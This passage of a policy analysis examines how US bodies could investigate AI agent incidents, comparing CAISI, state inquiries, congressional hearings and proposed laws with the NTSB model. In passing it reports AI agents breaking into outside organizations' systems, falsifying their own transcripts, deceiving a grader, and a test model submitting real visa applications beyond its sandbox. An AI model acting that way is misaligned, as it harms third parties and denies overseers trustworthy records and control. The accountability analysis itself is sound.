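In the United States, officials have relied on general law enforcement powers. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. California's attorney general has served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence.

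A subpoena could produce records that METR never saw, such as messages among the staff who let the test continue in June. But these offices look for violations of the law and are not set up to rerun a model or search its training data. The same is true of the courts. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

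### CAISI's money and authority

The federal office with the most relevant expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

The $10 million attributed to CAISI in September 2026 was only part of its budget. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Congress appropriated up to that amount for CAISI for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million, which is the full appropriation plus half of the loan.

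The larger figures in the debate are requests, proposals and estimates:

| Amount per year | What it is |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal year 2026 |
| $15 million | CAISI's approximate operating budget in 2026 |
| $20 million | The level in the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited version of the center |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 |
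| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a center that could carry out all its assigned tasks |
| $100 million | The level in a draft of the Great American AI Act |

IFP based its $84 million estimate on the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI in July 2025: recruiting experts, developing and running evaluations, tracking AI progress, and sharing the results. Staff for these tasks would cost about $52 million, and most of the rest would pay for support staff, contractors and computing. The estimate doesn't include a team to investigate companies after incidents, so CAISI would need more than $84 million to do what METR proposed.

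METR's estimate for one two-month inquiry is more than $10 million in credits. If CAISI had to pay for that much use of a company's models, a single investigation would use up everything Congress had appropriated for it that year. In an August report on AI that automates AI research, IFP repeated its recommendation of $84 million and urged Congress to pass legislation on incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

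More money would not give CAISI any authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it. The UK's AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding, more than three times its staff and apparently more influence within its own government.

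CAISI is also exposed to political interference. In April the White House removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. It has since renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

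The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing functions into law, which would make the center harder to sideline. The center would still be unable to enter a company's premises or demand its transcripts.

### Arnold and Llerena's case for a federal investigator

On September 8, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argued in The Guardian that Congress should create a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. They compared the attack on Hugging Face with plane crashes, train derailments and chemical plant explosions, after which government experts arrive with the power to compel evidence, preserve records and tell the public what happened. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined OpenAI's incident had done so with the company's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their article at length.

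Arnold and Llerena argued that no agency had "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. State attorneys general can compel evidence, while CAISI has people who understand the models. Arnold and Llerena wanted one organization that could demand documents and testimony, employ people able to examine the systems involved, and work with outside experts such as METR.

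The proposal is modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with added limits to protect AI companies. An investigation would open only when clear triggers were met and would cover only the incident itself. The law would protect certain confidential information. A single agency would have priority, so that a company would not face duplicate inquiries.

Any limit that confines an investigation to the incident needs careful drafting. OpenAI set the same limit for METR and defined the incident so narrowly that it excluded the agents' training. If Congress copied that definition, the new body could issue subpoenas but still couldn't look for a root cause. A better law would tie the investigation to the incident but let investigators trace its causes as far back as they go.

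### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB is an independent agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. Aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage and relevant records until NTSB investigators take charge of them. The investigators can enter the site, inspect records and equipment, and question people. If someone refuses, the board can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it.

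The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gets much of its technical help from the organizations involved in an accident. Under its party system, the board invites the airline, the manufacturer and the unions, for example, to assign specialists who know the aircraft. These specialists help gather facts under an NTSB investigator. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part. The companies may suggest conclusions, but the board writes the analysis and decides on the probable cause.

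The board issues recommendations, often to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, but it can't fine anyone or make rules. Federal law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a victim's lawyers can't use its finding of probable cause against the airline, though they can use the underlying facts. The aim is to let people explain what went wrong without turning the investigation into a trial.

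The NTSB's investigation of the January 2025 midair collision near Washington looked beyond the pilots' duty to watch for one another's aircraft. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the NTSB also found thousands of earlier occasions when airliners and helicopters had come unsafely close near the same airport. After a near miss in 2013, a working group had recommended that the FAA remove or relocate the helicopter route. The NTSB's chair criticized entire organizations for failing to act on data they already had.

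Nobody has published an inquiry of this sort into OpenAI. METR's proposal and its August investigation focused on the agents. An NTSB for AI would presumably also ask who at the company received the warnings in May and June, what they understood, and why they let the tests continue.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the main danger in the current inquiries is that investigators will focus on a model's behavior, neglect the environment its developers designed and the decisions managers made, and so build the company's defense for it. Words like "rogue" and "misaligned" help that defense because they suggest that the agent acted alone. The risk is real, but dropping the questions about behavior would be a mistake, because an agent that learned in training to deceive a grader may do so again under better managers.

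### How well the comparison fits AI

AI companies would worry that a federal investigator could expose trade secrets. The NTSB also handles confidential material from manufacturers, and the law forbids it to release cockpit voice recordings, although it can publish a written transcript of the relevant parts. An AI investigator could similarly read raw chains of thought and publish a selection. Training data would be harder to handle this way, because the explanation of an AI incident may itself be a valuable fact about how the company trains its models, whereas a report can explain which part of an aircraft failed without helping a competitor much. The investigator would therefore still leave out some of the most useful findings. Unlike in METR's arrangements, a public body would decide what to leave out, rather than the company under investigation.

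Compulsory investigations might also discourage companies from searching for misbehavior by their own AI agents. Anthropic found its break-ins because it chose to search its old test runs. A company that expected a subpoena after each discovery might search less thoroughly. Keeping investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits only partly helps, because the facts can still be used elsewhere. In aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and mechanics, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Congress could offer AI companies similar protections and reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment.

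Inquiries into OpenAI are already duplicating work. Giving one federal agency priority would spare the company's engineers from explaining the same logs to several sets of officials. It would not replace the other inquiries, which have different purposes. An attorney general, for example, wants to know whether OpenAI broke the law, which a safety investigator would have to avoid addressing.

Experts will be hard to hire. IFP's cost model assumes a salary of $195,200 for CAISI's technical staff, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, and METR couldn't find enough people even when it offered more than twice that. Arnold and Llerena propose bringing in outside groups. The new body would then depend on the same few researchers whose ties to the companies caused the September dispute. Those researchers would be in a stronger position, however, because a company could not end their access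 in response to an unwelcome finding.

The treatment of CAISI is the best argument against giving this work to an existing office. A White House that can remove a director after four days and stop publication could also delay a report on a company it likes or open an investigation of one it doesn't. The NTSB has some protection because its five members serve staggered terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. But that protection is limited. President Trump dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term ended.

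The comparison with plane crash investigations is weakest at the start of an investigation. A plane crash is hard to miss, but two of the organizations that Claude broke into had not noticed the break-ins. An agency that waits for a trigger depends on someone detecting and reporting the incident, so it would need a reporting law broader than California's, preferably one that covers alarming conduct as well as serious damage. It would also need some way to check that companies look at their own transcripts.

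### What Congress got from OpenAI

Congress can issue subpoenas, but individual members cannot. OpenAI refused to give its logs to House Democrats, who could not force it to because they were in the minority. Senators had similar trouble. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported in September that senators from the two parties had sent the company separate demands for information.

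The most prominent inquiry came from Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reported on September 10 that Hawley had called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, he gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and produce documents on its policies and how it had dealt with rogue agents. His main charge was that OpenAI had continued testing after detecting problematic behavior, and the evidence for this came from OpenAI's own August report.

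Those questions cover much of what METR's agreement left out, but a Senate subcommittee is poorly equipped to answer them. Although it can put a decision on the record and embarrass the person who made it, its staff could not check a claim about which training runs strengthened a behavior.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on September 30. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify, so the senators heard about the attack from METR's president, Chris Painter. Painter wrote in his statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), that it was critical for policymakers to have reliable, factual information about what AI systems had done. He called for more public disclosure of what the most advanced models can do and of incidents involving them, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability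 and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

This request is more modest than Arnold and Llerena's, and it fits METR's view of itself as a source of evidence. It also responds to Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, who raised the concern that nobody knows the full scale of the problem because companies may never report many incidents. Disclosure alone would not show why an incident happened, but outsiders can't ask for an investigation of an incident they haven't heard about.

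Other witnesses asked for more. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, summarized their proposals:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, wanted Congress to make companies disclose their incident logs to third parties.
- Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wanted a legal requirement for embedded evaluators throughout development. He also asked for monitoring and for reasoning that humans can read.
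- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the federal computer crime law for losses from an agent's attack. For serious injuries and deaths he favored strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that the company was careless.

Kokotajlo's and Hobbhahn's proposals would both help investigators by giving outsiders a company's records before the company had settled on its own explanation.

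Hawley was more interested in liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he told the hearing. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents commit hacking. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a strong reason to prevent attacks, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep engineers from speculating in writing about what caused earlier ones. In aviation, airlines pay damages while the NTSB investigates separately, and an AI law would need a similar separation.

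Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, feared that American companies would fall behind China if they alone slowed down. But Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which severely restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. This dispute matters more for rules that delay new models than for investigations, because finding out why agents attacked Hugging Face would take some engineers' time but would not by itself require OpenAI to stop building models.

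The day before the hearing, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, urged the government to examine systemic failures to inform regulation (*How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). His proposal resembles what the NTSB did after the Washington collision.

### Checking a developer and investigating an incident

Most of the bills before Congress would set up routine checks of AI developers, which differ from incident investigations. An auditor usually checks whether a company follows its own rules or an outside standard, while an investigator looks for the causes of a known failure. In June, a good auditor might have found that agents could reach the internet through OpenAI's package service, but explaining why hundreds of them used it to attack another company would have taken an investigator.

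Existing and proposed ways of investigating an incident differ in four respects that matter for finding a root cause:

| Arrangement | Who investigates | What they can compel | Who pays | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's August work at OpenAI | METR, with a Redwood researcher | Nothing | METR, with free credits from OpenAI | A report that OpenAI could redact |
| California's SB 53 | The company; the attorney general can pursue violations | Reports of listed incidents | The company and the state | A combined, anonymized summary each year from 2027 |
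| The EU's AI Act | The company; the AI Office can follow up | Documents, information and access to the model | The company and the EU | Little, because confidentiality rules apply |
| The NTSB | Federal investigators, with specialists from the organizations involved | Testimony, records and physical evidence | The federal government; companies pay their own specialists | The facts and the probable cause |
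| Arnold and Llerena's proposed body | Federal experts, with outside groups such as METR | Documents and testimony | The federal government | An account of the incident, without certain confidential information |

Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described a bill that six House members from both parties proposed two days after OpenAI's announcement in July. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for security audits by auditors that the Commerce Department accredits. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed the same day, would let federal authorities halt a model. In the Senate, Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill directing the FTC to create independent bodies that vet companies selling AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

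The draft Great American AI Act would go a little further. It would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to audit models. Companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The version of California's SB 813 that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let developers use certification by an approved private body as a defense in some lawsuits, but it did not pass that year.

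Allowing developers to use certification as a defense could work against root-cause investigation. Suppose a certified model breaks into a hospital's network. The developer would point to its certificate, and the body that issued it would have an interest in showing that the attack was unforeseeable, so someone else would have to investigate.

By December, three broader federal proposals had overtaken most of these bills. Transformer described them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. None had become law by December 4. They differ in ways that matter for incidents:

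- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. The regulator could act against a dangerous model, but an investigator would have no federal standard to measure the company's conduct against.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval at that stage would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage.
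- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what METR wanted, because its evaluators would already be inside when something went wrong.

All three proposals put their regulator in the Commerce Department. If the regulator had approved a model that later attacked someone, it would have to investigate its own approval. In aviation, the NTSB is separate from the FAA, so it could examine the FAA's part in the Washington collision. Congress could add a separate investigator to any of the three proposals.

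OpenAI and many of its critics have made overlapping demands of Congress. In September, the company asked for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A week later, organizations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute called for mandatory, independent audits in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). They also insisted that the government, not AI companies, set the standards, and that Congress leave strong state laws in place. The disagreement over who sets the standards matters for investigations too, because whoever writes them would also have the power to decide what counts as an incident.

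### The White House Accord and its December 31 deadline

While Congress debated, the White House relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

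The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Miles Brundage's "can pay but not select" rule was meant to prevent companies from choosing their own auditors. An auditor of internal controls could discover that a company ignores its security alerts, but the deadline does not determine whether anyone will ask these auditors to find out why an agent misbehaved.

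The White House has separately taken an interest in AI incidents since October, when Anthropic disclosed one involving visa applications. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a model Anthropic was testing had to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised.

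Anthropic itself had reported the episode to the government. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for companies to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. NIST and two security agencies published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, but these are voluntary.

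A single place to report incidents would be useful, and the Australian government might have learned of its Medicare breach much sooner if OpenAI had routinely reported to one. But the public may learn very little from a reporting process run by a defense official. The process also relies on the company to explain its own model, unless the government adds investigators who can check the explanation.

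### What voluntary arrangements have going for them

The administration has a reasonable argument for preferring voluntary measures. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise in AI and are free to slow their own models down if they consider the situation so dire. METR's experience supports the point about expertise, since OpenAI's engineers helped the investigators understand records that a federal official with a subpoena might have struggled to read.

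Voluntary access was also fast. METR began work at OpenAI eight days after the company admitted responsibility, and published within a month. By comparison, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give NIST a year just to write standards for AI agents. Methods for investigating AI agents are also changing quickly, so a law that prescribed today's techniques in detail could soon require investigators to use outdated ones.

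Cooperation has so far produced more evidence than public demands have. OpenAI let METR read its transcripts, but it refused House Democrats' request and did not attend the senators' hearing. Public funding also does not guarantee publication. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in the same summer that METR, a nonprofit with no legal powers, publicly reported that OpenAI's agents had falsified their own transcripts.

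OpenAI has tried to make its cooperation more regular. In mid-September, after identifying six new incidents, it published a voluntary playbook for reporting misbehavior publicly, with third-party auditors involved in more complex cases. This partly covers METR's two steps of logging incidents and investigating the worst, but the playbook is OpenAI's own and the company can change it.

A voluntary system is weakest when a company has the most to lose. Nobody could make OpenAI let METR examine its training or its response to the early warnings. A federal power to investigate would change such negotiations even if officials seldom used it, because OpenAI would have to consider what they might subpoena if it gave METR too little access.
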